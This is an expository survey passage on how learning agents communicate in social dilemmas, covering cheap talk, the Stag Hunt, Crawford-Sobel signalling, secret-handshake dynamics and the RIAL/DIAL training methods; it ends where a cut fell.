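# Learned communication and leader-follower signalling in multi-agent social dilemmas

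## What is a social dilemma, and what kinds of message can agents send in one?

A social dilemma is a situation in which each participant has a reason to act selfishly, although everyone would be better off if everyone cooperated. Fishing fleets that share a stock of fish face one, as do farmers who share an irrigation channel. Game theorists have studied social dilemmas since about 1950, mostly through small games. More recently, machine-learning researchers have built simulated versions and put learning programs, called agents, into them. People in a social dilemma usually talk. They make promises or threats, or one of them takes charge and tells the rest what to do. Whether this kind of communication could help learning agents depends a good deal on the payoffs.

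### The Prisoner's Dilemma and its relatives

The best-known social dilemma is the Prisoner's Dilemma. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997), an entry last revised in 2025, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row in early 1950; the story about prisoners came later, from Albert Tucker. Two players each choose, without seeing the other's choice, to cooperate or to defect. Four payoffs describe the game. Both players get the reward R if both cooperate and the punishment P if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets the temptation payoff T and the cooperator gets the sucker's payoff S. With T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, the game looks like this (the row player's payoff comes first):

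| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Column cooperates, Row gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If Column defects, Row gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting gives Row more either way, and the same holds for Column, so two players who each pick their better move get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

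A Nash equilibrium is an outcome from which no player can gain by changing its own move while the others keep theirs. In this Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual defection is an equilibrium because a player who switches alone drops from 1 to 0. The other outcomes are not equilibria, because a player can rise from 3 to 5 by abandoning mutual cooperation, or from 0 to 1 by defecting when it is the only cooperator. Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium, even though both players would do better under mutual cooperation.

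Not every social dilemma is this harsh. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, use a standard set of conditions that a two-player game has to meet:

1. R > P: mutual cooperation beats mutual defection.
2. R > S: mutual cooperation beats being exploited.
3. 2R > T + S: mutual cooperation beats taking turns at exploiting each other. (In the running example, taking turns averages 2.5 per round, against 3.)
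4. T > R, or P > S, or both.

The two halves of the last condition are called greed and fear. Greed means that T exceeds R, so a player facing a cooperator does better to defect. Fear means that P exceeds S, so a player facing a defector also does better to defect. *Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity* makes explicit that these terms refer to differences between payoffs, not psychological states. The table below compares the running example with Chicken and Stag Hunt, two classic games that each have only one of these properties. The numbers for those two games are from Leibo and colleagues.

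| Game | T | R | P | S | Greed (T − R) | Fear (P − S) | Equilibria without randomising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | both defect |
| Chicken | 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | one defects, the other cooperates |
| Stag Hunt | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 | both cooperate; both defect |

This difference matters a lot for communication. In Stag Hunt, a player who is sure the other will cooperate does best to cooperate too, so reassurance can help. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, reassurance if anything makes matters worse, because the gain from defecting is 2 against a cooperator but only 1 against a defector.

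### What a learner does with such a game

A reinforcement learner acts, receives a numerical reward, and shifts its policy (the rule, usually a neural network, that turns its observations into actions) toward actions that brought more reward. Since an action's reward may come only later, the agent maximises a discounted sum, in which a reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t, with γ between 0 and 1. Q-learning, a common method, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the long-run reward from taking action a in situation s. After each step, the agent moves that estimate slightly toward r + γ max Q(s′, a′), the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action available in the new situation. It mostly takes the action with the highest estimate and occasionally tries another. Policy-gradient methods instead adjust the policy directly, making an action more probable when it led to more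 discounted reward than expected.

In the running example, suppose such a learner has a partner that cooperates with probability q. Cooperating earns 3q on average. Defecting earns 5q + (1 − q), or 1 + 4q, which is 1 + q more, whatever q is. Two self-interested agents (agents that train only on their own rewards) that treat each other as part of the environment will therefore both learn to defect.

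In theory, repetition can sustain cooperation. If the same two agents keep meeting and can remember past rounds, each can cooperate until the other defects and then defect forever. An agent that defects first gains 2 once and loses 2 in every later round, so this pair of strategies is an equilibrium whenever the discount factor γ is at least one half. But permanent defection is also an equilibrium, and there is no particular reason for agents that learn independently to reach the better one.

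### Dilemmas in simulated worlds

In a payoff table, cooperation is a single choice. Leibo and colleagues objected that in real life cooperation takes time, comes in degrees, and has to be learned. They proposed the sequential social dilemma, a game played over many steps in a simulated world, in which "cooperate" and "defect" are labels for whole policies. To test whether a world qualifies, researchers take some policies that behave cooperatively and some that don't, play them against each other many times, and average the total rewards. These averages give R, P, S and T, and the world is a sequential social dilemma if they satisfy the conditions above.

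Leibo and colleagues used two small grid worlds. In Gathering, two players collect apples and can fire a beam that removes a rival for a while. In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey and earn more if both are nearby when it is caught. The agents were independent Q-learners. In Gathering, they learned to fire more often when apples were scarce. Larger networks made the agents defect more in Gathering and less in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues explain this by difficulty, since aiming a beam at a moving rival is harder than picking apples, while hunting together is harder than hunting alone. So when agents fail to cooperate in a world like this, the cause may be the incentives, or the agents may not have learned how to cooperate. A message channel that raises their rewards could be helping with either problem, but only the incentive problem is the social dilemma.

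Most later work uses two other worlds, Cleanup and Harvest. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) presents both in the form now common, although Harvest goes back to a 2017 game called Commons. Each world has five agents on a grid, and an agent gets a reward of 1 for each apple it collects.

In Cleanup, apples grow in a field fed by a river some distance away. As waste builds up in the river, the apples grow more slowly, and above a threshold they stop growing. Each episode starts just past that threshold, so nobody eats until somebody leaves the field to clean the river. Cleaning earns no reward. Each agent does best by staying among the apples while others clean, but if all five do that, all five get zero. This is a public goods problem because someone has to give something up to provide a benefit that everyone shares.

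Harvest is the reverse case, a commons in which agents cooperate by holding back. An apple can regrow only if other apples remain within two squares. The chance of regrowth per step is 5% with three or more apples in that range and 0.5% with one. A patch with no apples left stays bare for the rest of the episode. But each agent gains by picking the last apple before another does.

A two-by-two table can't describe a game with five players, so Hughes and colleagues compare the average payoff of a cooperator, R_c(i), with that of a defector, R_d(i), when i of the players cooperate. A player must earn more when everyone cooperates than when everyone defects, and more than when it cooperates and the others exploit it. Fear means that R_d(i) exceeds R_c(i) when few players cooperate, and greed means that it does so when many do. Both worlds are social dilemmas by this test. Agents trained only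 on the apples they collected themselves reached poor outcomes in both, even though they could penalize one another with a beam that takes 1 point from the user and 50 from the target.

Researchers still usually test their methods in these worlds. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) notes that researchers tested most of the methods it covers for such games on both Cleanup and Harvest. Newer suites such as *SocialJax* (2025) offer similar worlds.

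### Free, costly and binding messages

In experiments, an agent usually sends a message by outputting a symbol or a short list of numbers along with its action at each step. The other agents receive the message as an extra input, often one step later. Its effect on the dilemma depends on what, if anything, makes it credible.

Economists call a message cheap talk when it binds nobody and sending it doesn't change the payoffs. If both players in the running example announce "I will cooperate" before they move, the payoff table stays the same, and defection still gives the higher payoff in each column.

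A costly message reduces the sender's payoff. If every sender loses 1 point for making an announcement, defecting remains better by the same margins as before. To change the incentives, the penalty has to apply only to lying. Suppose an agent that announces cooperation and then defects loses f points. Defecting now yields 5 − f against a cooperator and 1 − f against a defector, compared with 3 and 0 for cooperating as announced. Honesty is better in both cases if f is above 2, because the penalty then exceeds both the greed and the fear in the game. This requires somebody to compare the agent's action with its message and impose the penalty, which a communication channel alone does not provide.

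A binding message goes further because the rules of the game enforce it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes non-cooperative games as those without the possibility of binding agreements, so adding such messages to the Prisoner's Dilemma changes the game. But an agent that unilaterally and unconditionally binds itself to cooperate will get 0, because its partner can now safely defect and collect 5. The agent would have earned 1 by staying silent. Its promise has to depend on the other side, as in one kind of contract that Du and colleagues describe, which takes effect only if both agents propose the same pair of actions.

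Messages may flow more in one direction than the other. A leader is an agent that acts, commits or sends a signal first, and a follower chooses after observing what the leader did. Going first doesn't help much by itself in the running example. If the leader visibly cooperates, the follower gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating, so it defects and the leader gets 0, which is less than the leader would have got by defecting. In Stag Hunt, cooperating first works because the follower then gets 4 by cooperating and only 3 by defecting. In Cleanup, a leader could instead name the agents whose turn it is to clean. This would settle who goes to the river, which five agents may find hard to do without a channel, but the named agents would still have a reason to stay in the field, where the apples are.

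### Why results from teams do not carry over

Most research on agents that learn to communicate concerns teams. In *Emergent Language*, Peters, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues (2024) survey 181 publications on protocols that agents develop through interaction, without pre-programmed meanings. They observe that meaningful communication might arise in a cooperative setting but not in a fully competitive one. Social dilemmas fall between the two because they are mixed-motive games, in which the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict.

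The layout of the review by Du and colleagues shows the same tilt. It discusses communication in the chapter on team games, where all agents receive one common reward, and sorts methods for social dilemmas under four other headings. Other-regarding preferences make an agent's reward depend on how the others fare. Hughes and colleagues took this approach when they penalised agents for earning more or less than their neighbours. Other-influence covers agents that take into account how their actions will change what others do. Reputation and norms cover agents that judge whether others comply with social rules and act accordingly. Contracts let agents commit themselves to joint actions or to future payments. Learned messages appear once, under other-influence, in a 2019 method by Jaques and co-authors that rewards an agent when its messages change what others do.

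A shared reward removes the dilemma from the running example. If each player receives the sum of the two payoffs, each gets 6 when both cooperate, 5 when only one does, and 2 when neither does. Cooperating is then better whatever the other player does. Hughes and colleagues chose not to use a group reward even as a baseline, because it assumes away the problem they wanted to study.

A shared reward also removes any motive to mislead, because the speaker gains whatever the listener gains from a message. Training therefore pushes both toward a code that works, and the hard part is finding one. Du and colleagues use football to show what changes when rewards are individual. A player who only wants the team to win will pass when a pass is the better option. If players are paid a bonus for each goal they score, teammates can no longer count on the pass. The conflict is sharper in the Prisoner's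 Dilemma. An agent that plans to defect gets 5 if its partner cooperates and 1 if not, while an agent that plans to cooperate gets 3 or 0. Both gain from persuading the partner to cooperate, so both have reason to send the same reassuring message. A listener trained on its own reward then has nothing to learn from that message and may end up ignoring the channel, an outcome game theorists call babbling.

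## Can talk that binds nobody change what self-interested agents do?

Babbling is hard to escape because a listener has no reason to attend to noise, and a speaker has no reason to choose messages carefully when nobody heeds them. Economists study the problem by taking a game they already understand, adding a round of free talk before it, and checking which new outcomes become equilibria.

### Adding a message stage to a game

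In *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, a monograph that translates between game theory and reinforcement learning, Garrido-Merchán (2026) defines the enlarged game in three stages. First, each agent learns its private information, if it has any. All agents then send a message at the same time, each from a finite list, and everybody sees every message. Finally, the agents choose their actions and receive the original game's payoffs. Since no reward depends directly on the messages, training can change what a speaker sends only through the messages' effect on what listeners do.

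Every equilibrium of the original game survives when messages are added. Agents can pick their messages at random, regardless of what they know or plan, and play their original equilibrium strategies whatever messages arrive. An agent then gains nothing by changing its message, because nobody reacts to it. Changing its action doesn't help either, because the others play as they did in the original equilibrium and the random messages contain no information it could use. The result is a babbling equilibrium.

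This is true even when the players want exactly the same thing. In an example from Garrido-Merchán, a sender sees whether the world is in state A or state B, each equally likely, and a receiver has to choose the matching action. Both get 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Without messages, the receiver guesses and both average 0.5. With two symbols, they can always match and get 1, regardless of which symbol stands for which state. But babbling is still an equilibrium, in which both players still average 0.5. Garrido-Merchán infers that a training run that ends with an unused channel has converged to one of the game's equilibria, and that a larger channel is no remedy. The claim about channel size seems right, but the claim about convergence is too strong, because agents can also stop using a channel when training has failed to find a code, and the two cases look much alike from outside.

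Farrell and Rabin (1996), in their economics survey *Cheap Talk*, find the babbling equilibrium absurd among people who share a language. They imagine a firm that wants to give a new employee, Sally, a job that suits her ability, which only she knows. If Sally wants the suitable job too, she will tell the firm how able she is. In theory, she could equally well say "swordfish" for high ability and "sauerkraut" for low, or the firm could treat everything she says as noise. In practice, listeners start from the usual meaning of the words and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. Communication between people who share a language can therefore fail because the listener doesn't believe the speaker, but not because the listener doesn't understand. Agents that learn a protocol from scratch have no usual meanings to start from, so their communication can fail for either reason.

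### No free message rescues the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma

In the running Prisoner's Dilemma example (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0), no equilibrium with messages does better than babbling.

Suppose that after a particular exchange of messages, Column cooperates with probability q. Defecting then earns Row 1 + q more than cooperating, as in the opening section. Column has seen Row's message but not Row's action, so q does not depend on Row's action. Row therefore gains at least 1 by defecting, whatever the messages were, and so does Column. A player who cooperates after an exchange that actually occurs could do better by defecting there instead, so both players defect in every equilibrium.

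The proof holds even if messages are effective. A persuasive message might raise q from 0 to 1, but the speaker's best action stays the same. Longer conversations and larger vocabularies don't change this, because the players still face the same payoff table afterwards.

The proof assumes that the payoffs capture everything the players care about. Farrell and Rabin point out that a real prisoner might threaten to kill an accomplice who confesses, and that experimental subjects often behave as if they valued mutual cooperation beyond its stated payoff. In either case, the game is no longer a Prisoner's Dilemma. A reinforcement learner trained on the payoffs in the table has no such motive unless someone adds it to the reward.

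### When is a promise believable?

Where two equilibria exist, talk might help players reach the better one. Farrell and Rabin propose two tests for a message about what the speaker intends to do. A message is self-committing if the speaker would want to carry it out once the listener believes it. It is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. "I will cooperate" fails both tests in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose instead that two friends want to eat together at one of three equally good restaurants. "I'm off to the second one" passes both tests, because a speaker who is believed will want to go there, and a speaker who is going elsewhere doesn't want to send her friend to the wrong place.

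The Stag Hunt lies in between. In 1990 the game theorist Robert Aumann published a version of it that has occupied economists ever since. Farrell and Rabin call the hunters Artemis and Calliope:

| | Calliope hunts stag | Calliope hunts rabbits |
|---|---|---|
| **Artemis hunts stag** | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| **Artemis hunts rabbits** | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

Both players hunting stag is an equilibrium, and so is both hunting rabbits. The stag equilibrium gives both players higher payoffs, but hunting stag is risky. If Artemis thinks that Calliope will hunt stag with probability p, stag is worth 9p to her and rabbits are worth 8p + 7(1 − p), or 7 + p, so she does better with stag only if p is above 7/8. Economists call hunting rabbits the risk-dominant equilibrium, meaning the one a player picks when she thinks the other is equally likely to do either. Garrido-Merchán notes that noisy independent learning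 tends to select the risk-dominant equilibrium even when another has higher payoffs. Talk could therefore change what the players do in this game if it can raise each one's confidence that the other will hunt stag above 7/8.

Aumann argued that non-binding talk can't change what self-interested agents do. Suppose Artemis announces that she will hunt stag. If she means it, being believed gets her 9 instead of 0. If she plans to hunt rabbits, being believed still gets her 8 instead of 7, because Calliope hunts stag and leaves her all the rabbits. Artemis will therefore make the announcement whatever she plans to do. The message is self-committing, because hunting stag is her best choice if she is believed, but it is not self-signalling, because she wants to be believed even when she plans to hunt rabbits. In Aumann's words, quoted in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness, 2000), an agreement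 to hunt stag "conveys no information about what the players will do".

Farrell and Rabin accept the logic but still suspect that talk would help a good deal in getting both hunters to hunt stag. A decent argument for their view is that if Artemis expects Calliope to believe her, hunting stag is her own best choice, because it gives her 9 rather than 8. She would lie only if she expected to be believed and then gave up a point, or if she had settled on rabbits before she spoke. The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether a speaker fixes her plan first and then picks words to suit it, or speaks first and then plans around the effect of her words. *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* reports experiments with people that support Aumann. With learning agents, neither order is given in advance, since training adjusts the message rule and the action rule together.

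Aumann's objection applies when T is greater than P, so that a defector would rather face a cooperator than another defector. If the lone rabbit hunter got 6 instead of 8, a hunter who planned on rabbits would prefer Calliope to hunt rabbits too, and would have no reason to announce a stag hunt. The objection also applies to the milder Stag Hunt in the opening section, with T = 3, R = 4, P = 1 and S = 0, where a liar gains 2 by being believed. But a hunter in that game needs to be only just over 50% confident that the other will cooperate before cooperating is the better choice.

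In Chicken, the two players want different equilibria. Each wants to defect while the other gives way, so both announce that they will defect, and the announcements don't settle who gives way. Farrell and Rabin describe the same stalemate between a couple who want to spend the evening together but disagree about where, and note that it disappears if both know which of them is in charge. They also cite a result by Rabin that with enough rounds of talk, each player can expect at least what it would get in the other's favourite equilibrium, in any equilibrium they regard as plausible. In the Chicken game from the opening section, that guarantees a payoff of 1, which a cooperator gets against a defector, while mutual cooperation would give each player 3. Public talk can in principle do better. *Correlation through Language Games* (Blume, 2025) shows that limits on what players can say and understand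 let them reach every correlated equilibrium of Chicken, that is, every outcome in which players willingly follow recommendations from a common random source.

### Talk about facts that only one side knows

Agents can also talk about the state of the world. Suppose an agent beside the river in Cleanup can see how much waste there is and the agents among the apples can't. They all want the river clean enough for apples to grow, but the agent at the river wants the others to clean somewhat more than they would if they could see the waste themselves. It therefore has a reason to exaggerate the amount of waste, but only up to a point.

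Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out in 1982 how much such a speaker can convey. In the version that Garrido-Merchán restates, the state θ is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The sender sees θ and sends a free message, and the receiver then chooses an action y. The receiver's loss is (y − θ)², so it wants to match the state. The sender's loss is (y − θ − b)², so it wants an action that is higher than the state by a bias b. In every equilibrium, the sender reveals only which of a finite number of intervals contains θ. The largest possible number of intervals is the largest whole number N for which

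2bN(N − 1) < 1.

This bound follows from the sender's temptation to exaggerate. Told that the state lies in some interval, the receiver chooses the interval's midpoint. A sender whose state falls exactly on the boundary between two intervals must be indifferent between the two messages, so the action it would like most, b above the boundary, has to lie halfway between the two midpoints. That can happen only if the upper interval is longer than the lower one by 4b. If the first interval has length ℓ, then N intervals have a total length of Nℓ + 2bN(N − 1). The total has to equal 1, and ℓ has to be positive, which gives the bound. It also gives the intervals themselves:

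| Bias b | Largest N that satisfies the bound | Next N, which fails | Distinguishable messages | What the messages can convey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | N = 3 gives 0.6 | N = 4 gives 1.2 | 3 | 0 to 0.13, 0.13 to 0.47, 0.47 to 1 |
| 0.1 | N = 2 gives 0.4 | N = 3 gives 1.2 | 2 | 0 to 0.3, 0.3 to 1 |
| 0.25 | N = 1 gives 0 | N = 2 gives exactly 1 | 1 | nothing |

If b = 0.1 and the true state is 0.25, the sender wants an action of 0.35. If the receiver took exact numbers at face value, the sender would claim 0.35 and get it. With only two messages available, "low" leads to an action of 0.15 and "high" to 0.65. Since 0.15 is closer to 0.35 than 0.65 is, the sender truthfully reports "low". When messages are this vague, even the smallest available lie would move the action too far to benefit the sender, which is also how Farrell and Rabin explain the result.

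Garrido-Merchán calls this a hard limit that no network architecture can exceed, and suggests that researchers who measure how much information passes between agents with conflicting rewards are really measuring the conflict. The idea is useful because it explains why a wide channel may carry very little information. But the theorem is about equilibria of a game with one sender, one receiver and a one-dimensional state. Agents that are still learning may exchange more than the bound allows until the sender discovers that exaggerating increases its reward. The bound also doesn't apply to a sender that can commit to a reporting rule before it sees the state, a case economists call Bayesian persuasion.

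Communication is harder still when the sender's preferences don't depend on the state. *Robust Communication Between Parties with Nearly Independent Preferences* (Barton, 2022) gives the standard argument. Suppose a sender ranks the receiver's actions in the same strict order in every state. If two messages led to different actions, the sender would always send the message that led to the action it preferred, so the receiver would learn nothing from it. A promise to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma has this structure, because the speaker wants the listener to cooperate whatever the speaker intends to do.

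Economists have found exceptions, which rely on the sender being exactly indifferent between the receiver's responses. Barton shows that these exceptions generally vanish once the sender has slight preferences that the receiver doesn't know about. When there are only two states, a slight concern for the receiver or a slight dislike of lying can restore communication. With more states, this doesn't always work, and concern for the receiver can even prevent communication. In one of Barton's examples, a salesperson can persuade a customer only by exposing her to the risk of a costly mistake. A salesperson with some sympathy for her is unwilling to do so, which leaves only uninformative babbling.

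### What repetition adds

The dominance argument applies to a single meeting. If the two players keep meeting, each can adopt the trigger strategy described in the opening section, which cooperates until the other player defects and then defects forever. To compare it with defecting all the time, add up the discounted rewards in the running example with a discount factor of 0.8:

| | Column plays trigger | Column always defects |
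|---|---|---|
| **Row plays trigger** | 15, 15 | 4, 9 |
| **Row always defects** | 9, 4 | 5, 5 |

Two trigger players each earn 3 a round, for a total of 3/(1 − 0.8) = 15. A player who always defects against a trigger player gets 5 in the first round and 1 in every later round, for a total of 9.

This is a Stag Hunt. Repetition has turned a game in which talk is useless into one with a better and a worse equilibrium, and talk might now help the players reach the better one. They need only modest confidence in each other, because trigger is the better choice if the other player chooses it with a probability above 1/7. Less patient players need much more confidence. At a discount factor of 0.5, the lowest at which trigger play is an equilibrium, a player would have to be certain that its partner would play trigger.

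Aumann's objection also applies here. A player who intends to defect forever gets 9 if the other adopts the trigger strategy and 5 if not, so it too will propose cooperation. Farrell and Rabin make this point about two competing firms, one of which tells the other, "You cut your output, and I'll cut mine." If both firms respond with trigger strategies, the proposal is self-committing, but a firm that means to cheat would also make it. Farrell and Rabin nonetheless doubt that such invitations are harmless, and note that antitrust law doesn't allow competitors to talk about prices.

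They add that an invitation would become self-signalling if cheating left a player sufficiently worse off than if nobody had ever cooperated. The players can't arrange this in the running Prisoner's Dilemma. A player who always defects gets at least 1 in every round whatever its partner does, so the 5 it got by deceiving its partner always leaves it better off than if nobody had ever cooperated. In Cleanup and Harvest, however, the penalty beam takes 50 points from its target, so agents could in principle make false promises unprofitable if one of them is willing to lose a point each time it fires.

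In theory, the repetition must also be open-ended. If both players know which round is last, the dominance argument applies to that round, and they will defect in it whatever happened earlier. This removes the threat that supported cooperation in the round before, so they defect there too, and so on back to the first round.

### The secret handshake

So far each player has chosen the best response to the other. Evolutionary models instead follow a large population in which each individual has a fixed strategy, individuals meet at random, and strategies that earn more become more common. Occasionally a few newcomers, called mutants, arrive with new strategies. In this setting a meaningless signal can have large effects, as Arthur Robson showed in *Efficiency in evolutionary games* (1990). His idea, called the secret handshake, works as follows in the running Prisoner's Dilemma.

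1. Everybody defects and earns 1. There is a signal that nobody uses.
2. A few mutants arrive who send the signal, cooperate with anyone else who sends it, and defect against everyone else. They earn 1 from the old defectors, like everybody else, but 3 from each other. If they make up a share x of the population they average 1 + 2x, so they spread until everyone cooperates.
3. New mutants arrive who send the signal and defect anyway. They get 5 from each handshaker they meet. When they make up a share y of the population, they average 5 − 4y and the handshakers average 3 − 3y. The difference, 2 − y, is always positive, so the copycats take over.
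4. Everybody is defecting again, and the signal no longer means anything. Defectors who don't bother to send it do just as well and can drift back in. Once the signal has fallen out of use, the cycle can start again.

The dominance argument still holds here, because a defector who sends the signal always earns more than a handshaker. Handshakers prosper only while no such defector exists, so Robson concluded that evolution can reach cooperation in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma "temporarily but not permanently".

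The handshake also depends on the signal being unused at the start. *Observations on Cooperation* (2020), which describes the same sequence of invasions, notes that free signals from a finite list barely change the set of equilibria, because the existing population can already be sending all of them. Mutants in such a population cannot recognise one another, so defection is protected, but a population of defectors that has fallen silent can be invaded.

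Signalling works much better in coordination games. Suppose everybody in Aumann's game hunts rabbits and earns 7. Mutants who send a signal, hunt stag with anyone who returns it and hunt rabbits with everyone else earn 9 with each other and still earn 7 with the rest. A copycat who sends the signal but hunts rabbits gets only 8 from a mutant, less than the 9 that mutants get from each other. Liars may well make the same announcement as honest hunters, as Aumann feared, but in an evolving population they earn less by it and die out. *Coevolution of deception and preferences* (2020) states more generally that evolution selects an efficient stable state if mutants can send messages that the existing population doesn't see or doesn't benefit from seeing.

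Robson thought the argument seemed to make the evolution of cooperation "ultimately inevitable" in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The table for repeated play shows why. A handshaker who plays trigger earns 15 with another handshaker, while a copycat who always defects earns only 9. But this protection can wear away, because in a population where everyone cooperates, unconditional cooperators do as well as trigger players and may slowly replace them. Defectors can then exploit the unconditional cooperators.

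If cooperation keeps rising and falling, the important quantity is the share of time a population spends cooperating. Wiseman and Yilankaya's *Cooperation, Secret Handshakes, and Imitation in the Prisoners' Dilemma* studies this with a signal that lowers the sender's payoff. This loss speeds up the last part of the cycle, because a defector who stays silent now earns more than one who signals. The published version shows that cooperation still occurs a positive fraction of the time as mutations become extremely rare.

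More signals should help too, since defectors who have learned to copy one signal may not have learned another. *Co-evolution of pre-play signaling and cooperation* (Santos, Pacheco and Skyrms, 2011) models a finite population whose signals have no fixed meaning and finds that cooperators benefit as the number of signals rises. With k signals, a strategy consists of one signal to send and a choice between cooperating and defecting in response to each signal. There are therefore k × 2^k strategies, which is 8 for two signals, 24 for three and 64 for four.

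*Evolution of costly signaling and partial cooperation* describes a related mechanism in simulations of a Prisoner's Dilemma. At any moment some signals are rare, and individuals who cooperate in response to a rare signal lose little, so such responses accumulate. Cooperative responses stay close to half of the total, but most of the time the most common outcome is that one player cooperates and the other defects.

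### Random exploration in a population that signals

Most of this theory assumes that new strategies appear very rarely, but reinforcement learners experiment all the time. *Exploration enhances cooperation in the multi-agent communication system* (Song, Shen and colleagues, 2026) therefore simulates a population in which sending a signal does not itself reduce the sender's payoff, and varies how often members try something at random.

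Each agent either announces an intention to cooperate or stays silent, then cooperates or defects depending on what the other agent signalled. This gives the eight strategies counted above for two signals. The payoffs are R = 1, P = 0, T = 1 + r and S = −r, so r measures both the greed and the fear in the game. Announcing and always cooperating carries no reasoning cost, and neither does staying silent and always defecting. The other six strategies, which either respond differently to different signals or act against their own signal, do carry a reasoning cost.

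In the main experiments, 2,500 agents occupied the nodes of a network and played with their neighbours, four each on average. At each update, an agent either switched to a random strategy, with a probability called the exploration rate, or considered copying a random neighbour. It was more likely to copy a neighbour that had earned more. Each simulation ran until agents had updated 30,000 times each on average, and Song and colleagues averaged cooperation over the last 5,000 rounds. They drew both r and the reasoning cost at random between 0 and 0.3.

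Without exploration, populations mostly ended up in full defection or full cooperation. With exploration, average cooperation peaked at a rate of about 0.001, or one random strategy switch per thousand updates, on all three network types with evenly spread connections. At higher rates it fell, then rose towards one half as behaviour became random. This later rise doesn't reflect successful communication, because half of all responses are cooperative when agents choose strategies at random.

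The peak comes from a cycle that resembles the secret handshake, with a different ending. These are the payoffs of the four strategies involved, worked out from the rules of the model before the reasoning cost (each entry is what the strategy on the left earns against the one at the top):

| | Conditional cooperator | Unconditional cooperator | Specious cooperator | Unconditional defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
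| **Conditional cooperator** (signals; cooperates only with signallers) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Unconditional cooperator** (signals; always cooperates) | 1 | 1 | −r | −r |
| **Specious cooperator** (silent; cooperates only with the silent) | 0 | 1 + r | 1 | −r |
| **Unconditional defector** (silent; always defects) | 0 | 1 + r | 1 + r | 0 |

Conditional cooperators correspond to Robson's handshakers. They can invade a population of defectors because they cooperate with one another but not with defectors. Once they are common, unconditional cooperators do slightly better than they do by avoiding the payoff penalty for reasoning. Specious cooperators can then invade, because they exploit unconditional cooperators but cooperate with one another. Unconditional defectors in turn exploit the specious cooperators, and the population returns to defection. On a lattice, conditional cooperators surround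 clusters of the other two cooperative types and keep defectors out until exploitation within the cluster destroys it.

How often cooperation spread depended on the exploration rate. At a rate of 0.00001, populations that started in full defection stayed there. At 0.0001, big waves of cooperation arose with long stretches of defection between them. At 0.001, the waves were still large and came more often. At 0.01 and above, random switches broke up the clusters before they could grow.

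The effect of exploration depended on the structure of the network. When every agent could meet every other, cooperation failed completely without exploration and barely improved with it. On scale-free networks, where a few hubs have many connections, agents cooperated almost perfectly without exploration, and more exploration reduced cooperation. Song and colleagues also found no exploration rate that helped when r or the reasoning cost was high. At a high reasoning cost, the conditional strategies die out, leaving an ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma between agents who always cooperate and agents who always defect, as in the earlier version of the model, *Network reciprocity turns cheap talk into a force for cooperation* (2025). Song and colleagues list fixed networks, a single binary signal and one exploration rate for all agents as further limitations.

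The dilemmas in these simulations are mild. On the same scale, with mutual defection at 0 and mutual cooperation at 1, the running Prisoner's Dilemma example has a greed of 1 and a fear of 0.5, while r never exceeds 0.3. The simulations that display the cycle use r = 0.02, so a successful defector gains 2% over mutual cooperation. The talk isn't entirely free either. A defector who falsely announces cooperation incurs the reasoning cost, a small penalty that an unconditional cooperator who announces it truthfully avoids. Song and colleagues suggest that a moderate reasoning cost helps by weeding out strategies that signal and then defect.

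They compare their exploration rate to the random actions of a reinforcement learner, but the learning rules differ. Their agents copy whole strategies from more successful neighbours, so conditional cooperation spreads from a thriving cluster even though a cooperator there could have earned more by signalling and defecting. A self-interested reinforcement learner tries signalling and defecting itself, finds that it earns more, and moves towards doing so.

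## What do reinforcement learners do with a free channel?

A reinforcement learner can find out what a free message is worth only from how the listener reacts. Suppose a speaker is about to take action a, and let P(b | m) be the probability that the listener takes action b after message m. On average, sending m instead of m′ changes the speaker's reward by

Σ_b [P(b | m) − P(b | m′)] · r(a, b),

where r(a, b) is the speaker's reward when it does a and the listener does b, and the sum runs over everything the listener might do. If the listener ignores messages, every bracket is zero and the speaker's choice of message drifts at random, which in turn gives the listener nothing to react to.

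### Training a team to talk

Deep networks first overcame this deadlock in teams, where no agent has a reason to lie. *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Assael et al., 2016) compares two ways of training agents that all receive the same reward.

In the first, reinforced inter-agent learning (RIAL), each agent is a Q-learner that treats a message as one more action. Its network estimates a value for each physical action and each message, and the agent usually picks the action and the message with the highest values. If a speaker happens to send a useful message before the listener understands it, the speaker gets no reward for it and becomes less likely to send it again.

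The second method, differentiable inter-agent learning (DIAL), gives the speaker much more detailed feedback. During training, the message is a real number that passes directly from the speaker's network into the listener's. A neural network learns by calculating how a small change in each of its weights would change its error. Because the two networks are joined, this calculation can run backwards from the listener's error, through the message, into the speaker's weights. The speaker then learns in which direction to adjust its message, whereas a RIAL speaker learns only whether a message led to reward. After training, the agents round each message to a single bit.

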